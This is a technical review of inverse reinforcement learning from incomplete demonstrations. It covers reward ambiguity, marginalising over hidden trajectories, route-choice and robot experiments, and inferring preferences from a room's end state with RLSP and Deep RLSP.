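People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that their result applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative, because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

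A learner could express such assumptions as a prior P(p) over planners. The likelihood of a reward function R then sums over planners, much as the marginal score sums over routes:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

Suppose a learner gives β = 1 a prior of 95% and β = −1 a prior of 5%, and initially considers it equally likely that the commuter values the park one unit above or below the road. If she takes the park on 73% of a million mornings, the posterior probability that she likes it is 95%. More mornings won't raise this probability, because it comes entirely from the prior on β.

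Some commenters on Armstrong's post thought it overstated the problem, since a few natural assumptions would exclude the absurd answers. One had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to reject a reward function that favoured stabbing. But an anti-rational person who wanted to be stabbed would also have made the sandwich, so the example rules out that reward function only if we already assume that people tend to do what they want. Another commenter suggested requiring that people achieve their goals much better than chance. Someone replied by asking what would follow if human actions were, for reasons nobody yet understands, making a dystopia more likely than random actions would. A learner with that requirement might conclude that people want the dystopia.

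Armstrong accepts that simple assumptions exclude many bad answers, including the ones in his post, but he doubts that a few such assumptions are enough to leave only safe answers. He says he wants to make IRL work rather than abandon it. Nobody in the exchange wrote down a set of assumptions precise enough to settle the question.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, tries to infer people's values by using the way those values depend on one another. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen the stranger near one, because a scorpion threatens other things people care about, such as their health. In his account, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the value it gains or loses by changing the chances of other valued outcomes. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −50 and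 not having it at 0, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth 50 × 0.06 = 3 units to her.

A learner can also reason in the other direction, from Miriam's vaccination to her dislike of flu. De Font-Reaulx warns that ordinary IRL might instead treat being vaccinated as rewarding in itself. Such a learner would keep recommending the vaccine even after flu had died out.

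His main concern is predicting values a person has never had occasion to show, and he treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem. The structure he describes doesn't rule out the anti-rational explanation. If we reverse the sign of every intrinsic value in his formula, all the other values reverse too and the relations between them stay the same, so a Miriam who longs for flu but always does the opposite of what she wants has equally well-organised values. But if we assume that people mostly pursue what they want, his approach could let a learner infer many values from a few.

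### Keeping several reward functions in play

When the evidence fits several reward functions, a learner doesn't have to pick one. Having summed over hidden trajectories to get the posterior p(θ | y), it can marginalise a second time, over θ. To act, the learner works out how good each action a would be under each θ, written U(a, θ), and chooses the action with the highest average:

Σ_θ p(θ | y) U(a, θ)

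Suppose the learner thinks there is a 60% chance that the park flat is worth 1 unit more to the commuter than the road flat, and a 40% chance that it is worth 3 units less because she has a pollen allergy. The most probable θ favours the park flat. But on average the park flat is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 units relative to the road flat, so the learner should recommend the road flat. The learner can also calculate that asking her, if she answered accurately, would produce an average gain of 0.6 units over recommending the road flat without asking, because she would get the park flat in the 60% of cases where she prefers it. A learner that has kept only its best estimate of θ has no reason to ask, because it has discarded the possibility that she prefers the road flat.

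For a fixed plan in a known environment, the total reward is linear in the rewards of the individual steps, so the plan with the highest average reward over the posterior is also the best plan for the posterior mean reward function. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), argue for using the posterior mode instead. They object that the mean averages over every reward function, including infinitely many that don't fit the behaviour, and that the best plan for it may include actions the person never took.

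Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is therefore to keep trying to move right. The learner receives the best action in every state and has to infer the two end rewards, given that they lie between 0 and 1. The best policy for the posterior mode is correct, but the best policy for the posterior mean chooses the wrong action at the left end.

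The prior favours the mode in this example. It consists of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the true rewards. Cutting them off at 0 and 1 moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54, while their peaks stay at the correct answers, 0.1 and 1. But when Choi and Kim tried a uniform prior, which has no peak, the mode still gave the correct policy, and the mean gave the wrong action in two states.

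Choi and Kim then compared the mode and the mean on larger problems. On a 24 × 24 grid with 36 unknown weights and the correct prior, the policy learned from the mode was worth 0.16 less than the demonstrator's, and the one learned from the mean was worth 2.21 less. In a car-racing task, a simulated driver who liked speed reached the goal in about 20 steps on average. The policy learned from the mode took 25 steps, and the one learned from the mean took 33. With a uniform prior on the grids, the mode's weights were further from the truth than the mean's in all four comparisons, but its policies were better in three of them.

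Whether this favours the mode depends on what the learner is for. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a program must identify what someone really wants if it is meant to understand their preferences, but not if it only imitates them. Choi and Kim's policies acted in the same environments as the demonstrations, so the comparison mostly measures imitation. The mode also depends on the choice of parameter. If the posterior for θ is a standard normal, its mode is 0, but the same posterior expressed in the route weight w = e^θ has its mode at w = 0.37, which corresponds to θ = −1. A learner that averages over the whole posterior makes the same decision with either parameter.

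### Observations that would narrow the answer

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each can exclude some reward functions that the other allows. Within a single environment, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest observing people in several. In the bus example with β = 1, both reward functions predict that the commuter takes the reliable bus 73% of the time. For the bus that is late half the time, one predicts 73% and the other 38%, so watching her at the second stop would distinguish them.

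Offering people more options can help too. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies groups of people who want different things from a language model, when the learner doesn't know who wants what. It shows that if each person makes only one choice between two options, the learner can't recover the mix of preferences, however many people take part.

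To see why, suppose a town has three routes to the station, one through the park, one half in the park and one along the road. They are worth θ, 0 and −θ to a resident. In one town everyone is indifferent, with θ = 0. In another, half the residents have θ = 2 and half have θ = −2. If each resident chooses between just two of the routes, both towns split 50–50 for every pair, because the lovers and haters of the park cancel out. With all three routes on offer, the towns look different:

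| Town | Park | Half and half | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half love the park, half hate it | 44% | 12% | 44% |

Fox and colleagues proved the general theorem in economics in 2012. It assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the options vary enough, that the options people see don't depend on their preferences, and that extreme preferences are not too common. Under these conditions, observing infinitely many people each choose once among three or more options is enough to determine the whole distribution of preferences.

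Several two-way choices from the same person can also work. If each resident chose twice between the park route and the mixed route, 79% of those in the divided town would make the same choice both times, compared with 50% in the indifferent town. But the number of varied comparisons needed to determine one person's preferences fully grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model could have very many.

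Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with three simulated personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice. The learner used EM to estimate each person's posterior probability of belonging to each type, and trained a separate language model for each type. With three-way choices, the best model for each of the opposite types predicted that type's preferences correctly 58% of the time. With two-way choices the figures were 52% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%. For the third type, accuracy was slightly higher with two-way choices, at 65% against 63%. Models trained with the true types known reached 71% to 77%, so adding a third option closed only part of the gap.

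Choices cannot distinguish a rational person from an anti-rational one with the opposite values, however many options are available, because reversing the signs of both β and θ does not change the probability of any choice.

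## How well are preferences recovered from partly hidden demonstrations?

Researchers who test IRL on incomplete records usually assume they know how the person plans, which sets aside the anti-rational explanations. They ask the narrower question of how close a learner can get, from a demonstration with missing or noisy parts, to what it would have inferred from a perfect record.

Few of these studies measure the error in θ. Several use inverse learning error (ILE), the gap in value, under the true reward function, between the demonstrator's policy and the learner's. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, prefer it because very different reward functions can lead to similar policies, so comparing reward weights could make a good learner look bad. For the same reason, a low ILE is good evidence that the learner can act well in the environment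 it trained in, but weaker evidence about what the person values.

### Leaving out the gaps

The simplest method maximises the likelihood of the recorded steps without summing over the possible hidden ones. Bogert, Lin and colleagues, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, point out that if a feature occurs only in hidden states, the gradient for its weight is zero, so the method may never learn it.

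Hiding only some of the relevant steps can be worse, because it can reverse a preference. Suppose the commuter takes the park route on 60 of 100 mornings, but her phone often loses its signal under the trees, so it records all 40 road mornings and only 20 of the park mornings. A learner that leaves out the 40 blank mornings estimates a park share of 33%.

Marginalisation corrects this only if the model includes the reason for the gaps. If the model specifies that the signal never fails on the road, every blank morning must be a park morning, and marginalisation recovers the 60%. If the model assumes that the signal fails equally often on both routes, the blank mornings drop out of the likelihood and the estimate is 33% again. Single-trajectory estimation also gives 60% under the first assumption, but under the second it fills in the road on all 40 blank mornings and gives 20%.

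Experiments on occlusion tend to avoid this problem by telling the learner where it can't see. In Bogert and colleagues' simulation, a drone follows a fugitive across a grid of 12 sectors, some of them forested. The drone has a map of the forest, so losing sight of the fugitive is a clue to where he is.

### Averaging over the gaps with EM

Bogert and colleagues' method, which later work calls HiddenDataEM, applies EM to maximum-entropy IRL. It fills in the feature totals of the hidden steps with their posterior averages, so it sums over those steps and maximises over θ.

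Bogert and colleagues prove that, if the probability of a complete trajectory has the usual exponential form, the result also maximises the likelihood of what the learner saw. With hidden data this form is only an approximation. The problem can also have several local solutions, so their program runs EM from several starting points and keeps the solution with the highest entropy, which is the one that makes behaviour least predictable. Single-trajectory estimation instead favours preferences that make the hidden path certain.

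Bogert and colleagues tested the method on people sorting 24 balls into two bins. Some of the balls were soft clay, standing in for ripe fruit, and needed a gentle grip. Cameras tracked the sorter's arm, but nothing measured the force of the grip, which was the hidden part of each action. Gentle grips took longer on average, so the model included the duration of the previous action, in 12 bands. They report that a robot arm learned to sort the balls and to handle the soft ones gently. This depended on the difference in timing, because if both grips had taken equally long, averaging over them would have given the robot no information about which one people preferred for which ball.

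### Listening to a patrol

Shahryari and Doshi extended this approach to noisy recordings. In their main test, one wheeled robot hides near a hallway that another robot patrols, and has to reach a goal without being seen. Most of the time it can only hear the patroller. The intensity of a sound falls with the square of the distance, so for a patroller moving at a steady speed it follows the curve

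f(t) = k / (at² + bt + c)

within each time step. A rising curve suggests that the patroller is approaching, which gives the learner information about the action as well as the position.

The learner treats the whole patrol as hidden, so it uses EM to maximise over θ while summing over every trajectory that could have produced the sounds. It approximates the sum by Gibbs sampling, which redraws one hidden step at a time, given the neighbouring steps and the sound.

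Shahryari and Doshi compared averaging with what they call the most likely trajectory method. At each time step, this method picks the state and action that make that moment's sound most probable, and then it runs ordinary IRL on the result. In their simulations it was faster than averaging but less accurate, especially when they added a lot of noise. With physical robots, the intruder succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with averaging, 4 of 10 with the most likely trajectory method and 1 of 10 when it simply attacked after a random wait. Ten runs are too few to show that averaging is better than the most likely trajectory method, since a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time if the two were equally good.

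Their baseline considers each moment alone and ignores both how the patroller can move and its likely preferences, so it can place the patroller at opposite ends of the hallway in consecutive steps. The Viterbi algorithm would never choose such an impossible path, so despite its name, the baseline is not the single-trajectory estimation of the earlier sections.

The two methods can err in opposite directions. Suppose the commuter takes the park on 60% of a very large number of trips, and her phone records one position per trip, which is on the correct route 80% of the time. The phone records her in the park on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of trips.

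| Method | Park share | θ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalisation | 60% | 0.41 |
| Likeliest route for each reading alone | 56% | 0.24 |
| Highest single-trajectory score | 100% | ∞ |

Taking each reading at face value understates her preference, because errors in the readings pull the share towards 50%. Using the joint score exaggerates it without limit. Hard EM starting from 50% would get stuck at 56%. So the robots' results are evidence against choosing each step separately, but they provide little evidence about choosing the best complete path.

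*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* and HiddenDataEM both approximate the maximum-entropy problem with hidden data. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) proposes a new version of the problem for noisy observations, which it also solves with EM.

### Adding up every missing route

A real road network can have infinitely many routes between two recorded points, because a driver can go round in circles. Mai and colleagues showed in 2019 that a learner can still compute the sum over these routes exactly by solving linear equations.

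Suppose the log shows the commuter at corner A and later at a café. From A, she goes straight to the café with probability 0.3 and to corner B with probability 0.5. From B, she goes to the café with probability 0.4 and back to A with probability 0.2. Otherwise she goes somewhere from which she won't reach the café. If h(A) and h(B) are her chances of reaching the café from each corner, then

h(A) = 0.3 + 0.5 h(B)

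h(B) = 0.4 + 0.2 h(A)

and h(A) = 0.56. Two equations have added up every route, including those that go back and forth between A and B any number of times. The most probable route, straight to the café, accounts for 54% of the total.

Their learner chooses θ to maximise the likelihood of the recorded links, with the missing links summed out in this way. One set of equations covers all the gaps in trips with the same destination, so the number of sets to solve doesn't grow with the number of gaps. The method also solves equations for the drivers' policy, which have a unique solution if the network has no loops or if every link carries a large enough travel penalty. With three onward links at every corner, for example, a penalty of 1.2 units per link is enough, since 3e^(−1.2) = 0.90 is below 1.

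Mai and colleagues removed a continuous stretch from each of 1,832 recorded car trips, fitted θ to what was left and checked how well the result predicted the complete trips. When the chance of removing each link was below 40%, summing exactly over the gaps did visibly no better or worse than ignoring them. At 90%, it did clearly better.

When the gaps were long, EM unexpectedly did worse than ignoring them. To save time, this version of EM considered only routes of up to five or eight links and dropped any gap that none of them could bridge. If a driver had taken twelve links where eight would do, EM averaged over shorter routes that he had not taken. Using a poor set of candidate routes can therefore be worse than ignoring the gap. This is also a risk for single-trajectory estimation, which uses only one route.

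In *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations*, Mai, Bui and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with trips from the Swedish town of Borlänge, this time removing links independently of one another. They fitted a recursive logit, which is a Boltzmann model with the same amount of noise on every street, and a nested version that lets the noise vary. The table shows how much lower each learner's log-likelihood on the complete trips was than that of a learner trained on those trips, averaged over ten runs.

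| Model | Links removed | Exact sum | Sampled EM | Gaps ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Recursive logit | 50% | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Recursive logit | 90% | 6.8 | 23.3 | 32.9 |
| Nested | 10% | 96 | 131 | 200 |
| Nested | 50% | 366 | 506 | 521 |
| Nested | 90% | 497 | 665 | 522 |

For the simpler model, ignoring the gaps does little harm to the estimates until most of the links have been removed. The sample contains more than 37,000 choices and the model has only four weights, so a quarter of the data is enough to estimate them. The links were also removed at random, whereas a signal that fails under trees leaves gaps in particular places.

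The nested model's losses are too large to be explained by missing information. The model has seven parameters, and if it were correct and the program had found the best fit, removing 10% of the links should produce a loss of about one unit, not 96. Its likelihood can have several peaks, so the program may have stopped at poor ones. The learner that ignored gaps did better with 70% of the links removed than with 60%, which also suggests a problem with the search. The nested model may also be mis-specified, in which case the weights that best fit the partial trips may differ from those that best fit the full trips. Summing exactly over hidden routes does not correct a poor search or a mis-specified model.

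The sampled EM results also need care. The published algorithm draws five routes for each gap in proportion to their probability, then weights each route by its probability again, which counts the probability twice unless the program discards repeated routes. With many draws, the weights would be proportional to the square of the probability, which is κ = 2 in the family that runs from marginalisation (κ = 1) to the single trajectory (κ = ∞). In the café example, the direct route's share would rise from 54% to 69%. Some of EM's loss may therefore come from favouring the most probable routes, and some from using only five draws.

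A good likelihood doesn't guarantee accurate weights either. In their 2019 paper, Mai and colleagues trained on the complete trips with two programs that should have given the same answer. One of the four weights was −21.4 with one program and −20.2 with the other, though the log-likelihoods differed by only 0.14. When drivers almost never choose a feature, their trips contain little information about exactly how much they dislike it.

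### Sorting onions

Suresh and Doshi put the sum inside a posterior over rewards in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*. Their method, MMAP-BIRL, maximises

p(θ) Π_y Σ_z p(y, z | θ)

over θ, with one factor for each demonstration. The hidden part z includes the true states and actions behind noisy readings as well as the steps that were out of view. The method needs to know how noisy the sensor is and which steps it missed.

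The method uses gradient ascent on the posterior. To shorten the sum, it searches forwards from the last observation before a gap and backwards from the first one after it, and keeps only the possibilities that both searches reach. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the length of the gap, whereas a forward-backward pass grows only linearly.

Suresh and Doshi first tested MMAP-BIRL on a 4 × 4 grid where a drone watches a fugitive who wants to reach one sector and avoid two others. Trees hide between 10% and 40% of his steps. A tunnel leads into the goal sector, and the drone's camera has a 30% chance of placing him at the wrong end of it. ILE rose as more steps were hidden, but less for MMAP-BIRL than for a version of HiddenDataEM to which they had added the same noise model. That version builds on Bogert and Doshi's *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse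 Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*.

The larger test was a sorting line with 144 states. The learner watched 12 human demonstrations of someone picking out blemished onions, with about 30% noise in what it saw, and a robot arm then used the learned policy on 50 real onions. The 2021 preprint of *Marginal MAP Estimation* reports these results:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
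|---|---|---|
| MMAP-BIRL | 0.92 | 0.767 |
| HiddenDataEM | 0.615 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of the removed onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of the blemished onions that the robot removed. The figures mean that MMAP-BIRL removed 23 of the 30 blemished onions in its batch and 2 good ones, while HiddenDataEM removed 16 of the 25 in its batch and 10 good ones. If we treat the onions as independent trials, a gap in precision this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but the gap in recall could easily be due to chance. The onions are not fully independent, though, because a single learned policy handled each batch.

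The version published in 2022 also reports better precision and recall on the physical robot. It adds a comparison with Choi and Kim's method, which models neither gaps nor noise. It gives β as 0.3, but the preprint gives 0.03, and anyone repeating the work would need to resolve the difference.

HiddenDataEM also averages over the hidden steps, so MMAP-BIRL's advantage over it is not evidence that marginalisation works better than single-trajectory estimation. MMAP-BIRL also has a prior on the weights and follows a gradient, while HiddenDataEM uses EM and an approximate objective. Any of these differences could explain the result on the onion-sorting task.

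### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the sum over hidden trajectories with the most probable complete trajectory under the same model. Shahryari and Doshi come closest, but their baseline chooses each step separately. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Process for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2022) describes a simulated robot that learned to sort produce from a view with gaps and misleading clutter. Their method came second only to a learner with perfect knowledge of the trajectory. That shows how much the missing information reduced performance, but not whether a single best reconstruction would have done worse.

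*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how much relevant information might be missing from the record, without reconstructing the missing observations. It gives each trajectory one hidden factor that stands for everything relevant the record left out, such as the weather on a commuter's walk. If the estimate is large, the researcher should collect better data or treat later analyses with caution.

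Studies of GPS data could easily use single-trajectory estimation without calling it that. A receiver records positions, which researchers have to match to streets before they can fit a model of route choice. If they keep only the best-matching route and estimate preferences from it, the estimate doesn't reflect any uncertainty about the route. Mai, Bui and colleagues say that earlier work on missing data in route choice concentrated on improving the GPS data and the matching, rather than the estimation that follows. Even the "complete" trips in their own test probably depend on an earlier matching step.

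A direct comparison would need only a small change to the Borlänge experiment. For each gap, the program would search for the most probable route instead of solving the linear equations. This is a shortest-path problem if the length of each step is −ln P(next link | current link). In the café example, the direct route has length 1.20 and the route through B has length 1.61. A fair comparison would give both learners the same features, prior, gaps and starting points, and would recompute the best route whenever θ changes. It would also report the single-trajectory score at each answer, since hard EM can look good merely because it stopped at a local optimum.

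Real drivers' true weights are unknown, so the experiment also needs simulated drivers with a known θ. Researchers could then measure the error in the estimated weights and how much reward a driver would lose by following the learner's advice after a road closed. Running the experiment with 100 trips and again with 100,000 would separate bias from sampling error, because the larger sample would reduce only the sampling error. Listing some streets as several near-identical links, while keeping the drivers' behaviour fixed, would test whether the estimated weights depend on how the map represents streets.

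Simulated drivers who follow the learner's model exactly give marginalisation an advantage, because it is consistent when the model is correct. Some simulated drivers should therefore depart from the model, for instance by never considering long detours to which a Boltzmann model gives some probability. A single trajectory has its best chance of outperforming marginalisation under those conditions. The researchers could then test which case is closer to how people drive by fitting θ to real trips in one part of town and checking its predictions on complete trips in another.

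## Can preferences be inferred from an end state alone?

The learners in the road and robot experiments had part of a trajectory, or at least noisy readings of one. A household robot that Alice has just switched on has seen only the room as she left it. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) explains why the room might be enough, using the example of a house of cards. A visitor who finds one on a table knows not to knock it down, because someone must have built it and nobody would go to that trouble without caring about the result.

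*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) makes the role of effort explicit. The unbroken vase in Alice's room is informative because keeping it intact took care. Dust settles on it whatever she wants, so a dusty vase is only weak evidence of her preferences. The robot therefore needs to know how the room would change without Alice. If its model omits that dust settles by itself, the robot may conclude that she made the vase dusty on purpose.

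### Summing over every past

Shah and colleagues call their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). Time runs from −T, when Alice starts acting, to 0, when the robot sees the state s_0. RLSP scores θ by the total probability of all the pasts that end in s_0:

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(s_{−T}, a_{−T}, …, s_{−1}, a_{−1}, s_0 | θ)

The sum covers every earlier state and action. Its gradient is the posterior-weighted average of full-trajectory gradients, as in any marginalisation, but here each trajectory is an entire imagined past. RLSP computes this average exactly by dynamic programming:

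1. Working backwards from time 0, it finds F_t(s), the feature totals Alice can expect from time t onwards if she is in state s. F_0(s) = f(s), and before that F_t(s) = f(s) + Σ_{a,s′} π_t(a | s) T(s′ | s, a) F_{t+1}(s′).
2. For each action, it computes how much that action changes the expected totals: g_t(s, a) = f(s) + Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) F_{t+1}(s′) − F_t(s).
3. Working forwards from time −T, it finds the probability p_t(s) of each state, along with a running total G_t(s) that starts at zero: G_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_{s,a} T(s′ | s, a) π_t(a | s) [p_t(s) g_t(s, a) + G_t(s)].
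4. The gradient is G_0(s_0) / p_0(s_0).

Suppose Alice chooses once between two equally long paths, one of which breaks a vase, and the only feature is 1 if the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0 she breaks it half the time, so F is 0.5 before she chooses. For the path around the vase, g = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The vase ends up intact with probability 0.5, so G = 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 for that state. Dividing G by that probability gives a gradient of −0.5, so RLSP lowers the weight on broken vases.

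The inferred reward is not much use on its own. RLSP chooses θ to make s_0 a likely result of Alice's efforts, so a robot that maximised the inferred reward would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add this reward to one that Alice specifies for the robot's task, using a factor λ to balance the two.

### Five small worlds

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" tests RLSP in grid worlds where the specified reward leaves out something Alice cares about. In all of these tests, the robot is given her starting state. The paper compares the RLSP robot with three others. One follows the specified reward alone. Another is also penalised for any change to the features of s_0. The last uses relative reachability, which penalises actions that make states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

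| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full task specified | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
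| Batteries, part of task specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train test, the robot penalised for changes immediately steps on the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, which changes regardless of what Alice wants, but it gives a negative weight to a broken train.

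The apple test has no specified reward. Alice started with an empty basket, and the robot finds two apples in it. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, so the robot picks more. RLSP also gives a small positive weight to carrying an apple, which is spurious but does no harm here.

Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to show what RLSP can do, supplied its features by hand, and tuned λ and the corresponding settings for the other methods. The table therefore shows that an end state can contain enough information to recover a preference, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen in a real house.

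### Two explanations for a missing battery

In the battery test, the toy train stops if it runs for ten time steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and the robot finds one left and the train running. RLSP infers both that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries. Shah and colleagues explain that the two preferences are nearly indistinguishable, since using up a battery satisfies either.

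Let u be the value to her of a running train and v the value of having one battery fewer. Suppose the evidence determines only their sum, which is 2, and the prior on each is a standard normal. The most probable answer is u = v = 1, but u = 2, v = 0 and u = 0, v = 2 fit the evidence equally well. The posterior for each value has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, even though the robot knows the sum exactly.

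This does no harm in the test because both preferences recommend putting the second battery in the train. In a real house, a robot that acted on v = 1 might throw away the batteries Alice was keeping for her smoke alarm. Watching her put the first battery in the train wouldn't show which preference she has, since that act serves both. The ambiguity therefore doesn't depend on whether the robot sums over possible pasts or imagines just one.

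A posterior over θ would at least reveal the problem. Shah and colleagues describe a version of RLSP that draws samples from p(θ | s_0). It proposes a small random change to θ and always accepts the change if the posterior probability rises. If the probability falls, for example to a third, it accepts the change one time in three. They reduced the samples to their mean, which would again hide the disagreement between u and v. In initial experiments, this version was slower and noisier than following the gradient. They suggest that future work could use the full set of samples to find the uncertain features and ask Alice about them.

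### The vase nobody walked past

RLSP fails the last test because no reasonable path to Alice's goal would have broken the vase. She started in the bottom left corner, and the vase was nowhere near her shortest route, though it stands on the robot's. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks straight through the vase.

That weight is reasonable given what the robot knows. If an indifferent Alice would have left the vase intact 99.9% of the time, finding it intact raises the odds that Alice is careful by a factor of at most 1.001. The penalty-based robots avoid the vase only because their penalties apply to changes like breaking it, whether or not anyone minds.

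Surprisingly, the robot does better without being given the starting state. When Shah and colleagues replaced the known starting state with a uniform distribution over all states, RLSP's inference also included pasts in which Alice started at the purple door. Her shortest route from there would have broken the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she wanted it unbroken, and the robot went around it.

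The change had smaller effects elsewhere. In the original vase room, the weight against broken vases shrank, because in many of the new pasts Alice had no chance to break one. A small positive weight on carpets fell to about zero, the correct value. With a known start, Alice crossed a carpet in most of the few pasts that fit the end state, so RLSP had wrongly inferred a preference for carpets. The apple weight also fell, since Alice might have started with apples already in the basket, but the robot still picked apples.

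RLSP also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes a much shorter time than the true one, almost any reward fits and it learns little. If it assumes a longer time, an intact vase becomes stronger evidence of care, but two apples in 100 time steps suggest that she hardly wanted apples. The battery test goes wrong at 100 steps because a running train would mean that Alice waited until the 98th to put the battery in, which hardly any reward function would lead her to do.

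### What a single imagined past would lose

Shah and colleagues did not try RLSP with only the most probable past, but we can work out what would happen in a simple case. Suppose Alice has crossed a room ten times, and each time she had three equally long routes, one over a carpet, one over bare floor and one through a vase. Of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of crossings, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leave the vase intact. If she had no preferences, the vase would have had only a 1.7% chance of surviving, so its survival is informative about her preferences.

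A learner that imagines only one past still takes some account of the vase, because the probability of each imagined step depends on the alternatives. Starting from indifference, both methods give broken vases a gradient of −1/3 per crossing, but they give the carpet different gradients. Marginalisation gives the carpet and the floor equal probability, so the carpet's gradient is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. If the single imagined past goes over the carpet, the gradient is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, as though the robot had watched her choose the carpet ten times.

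With a standard normal prior on each weight, and each crossing treated as a separate Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the best estimates are:

| Method | Liking for the carpet | Dislike of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalisation | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Single most probable past | 1.88 | 0.65 |

A fondness for carpets would also have kept her away from the vase, so marginalisation treats it as part of the explanation, while inference from the single past treats it as the main one. If a short cut through the vase later saved the robot one unit of walking, a robot using the first row would go round the vase and one using the second would break it.

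An unknown starting point makes the loss worse. Suppose Alice was equally likely to have started in a corner or at a door. From the corner, her only route avoids the vase. From the door, she would break it 90% of the time if indifferent and 1% of the time if careful. The total probability of an intact vase is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 for an indifferent Alice and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.995 for a careful one. A learner that began with even odds would assign a 64% probability to her being careful.

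For both Alices, though, the most probable single past starts in the corner and has a probability of 0.5, so a learner that keeps only that past stays at 50%. Leaving the vase alone took no care in that past, and the learner discards the pasts that made the vase informative.

### Simulating backwards

The exact sum needs a table of every state, which is impossible for a robot whose joint positions vary continuously. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah et al., 2021) replaces the sum with sampled pasts. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict which action led to a given state and another to predict the state before that action. It alternates between the two to work backwards from s_0 one step at a time.

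For each update of θ, Deep RLSP runs 200 simulations backwards from what it observed. It then runs simulations forwards from the points they reach, using the behaviour that the current θ predicts. The gradient is the difference between the average feature totals of the backward and forward simulations. If the current θ implies that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward simulations break it, but the backward ones can't, because they must end with it intact. The update then raises the reward for an intact vase.

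Another network learns the features, but the reward remains a weighted sum of them. Lindner and colleagues explain that one state contains too little information to learn an unrestricted reward, since a learner could fit that state by giving it a reward of 1 and every other state 0.

Deep RLSP matched the original algorithm's behaviour in the grid worlds when the features were supplied by hand. Lindner and colleagues then tried it on bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained a policy on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP one or more states from that policy's behaviour. The table gives returns for a single observed state, averaged over three runs. GAIL, an imitation method, was also given the action taken in that state and the state that followed.

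| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

AverageFeatures imagines no past at all. It simply rewards states whose features resemble those of the observed one, yet it got 93% of the best return for running backwards, against 43% for Deep RLSP. The observed state includes the speed of each joint, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already shows most of what running involves. (With three runs, the forward-running scores are too noisy to rank the two methods.)

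The past matters more when the state doesn't show what the person wanted. In the battery world, AverageFeatures infers from the presence of a battery that nobody should use it up. Deep RLSP also learned from one state to balance the cheetah on its front leg, which AverageFeatures could not do. Lindner and colleagues had to judge this by watching videos, and their attempt to measure the similarity was inconclusive.

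Deep RLSP simulates at most ten steps into the past. Lindner and colleagues tried up to 30, but the results got worse, probably because errors in the backward model accumulate. More thorough optimisation of the learned rewards for balancing and jumping also made the behaviour worse, with some cheetahs falling over or doing forward flips. This is evidence against treating the learned reward as an account of what the demonstrator valued.

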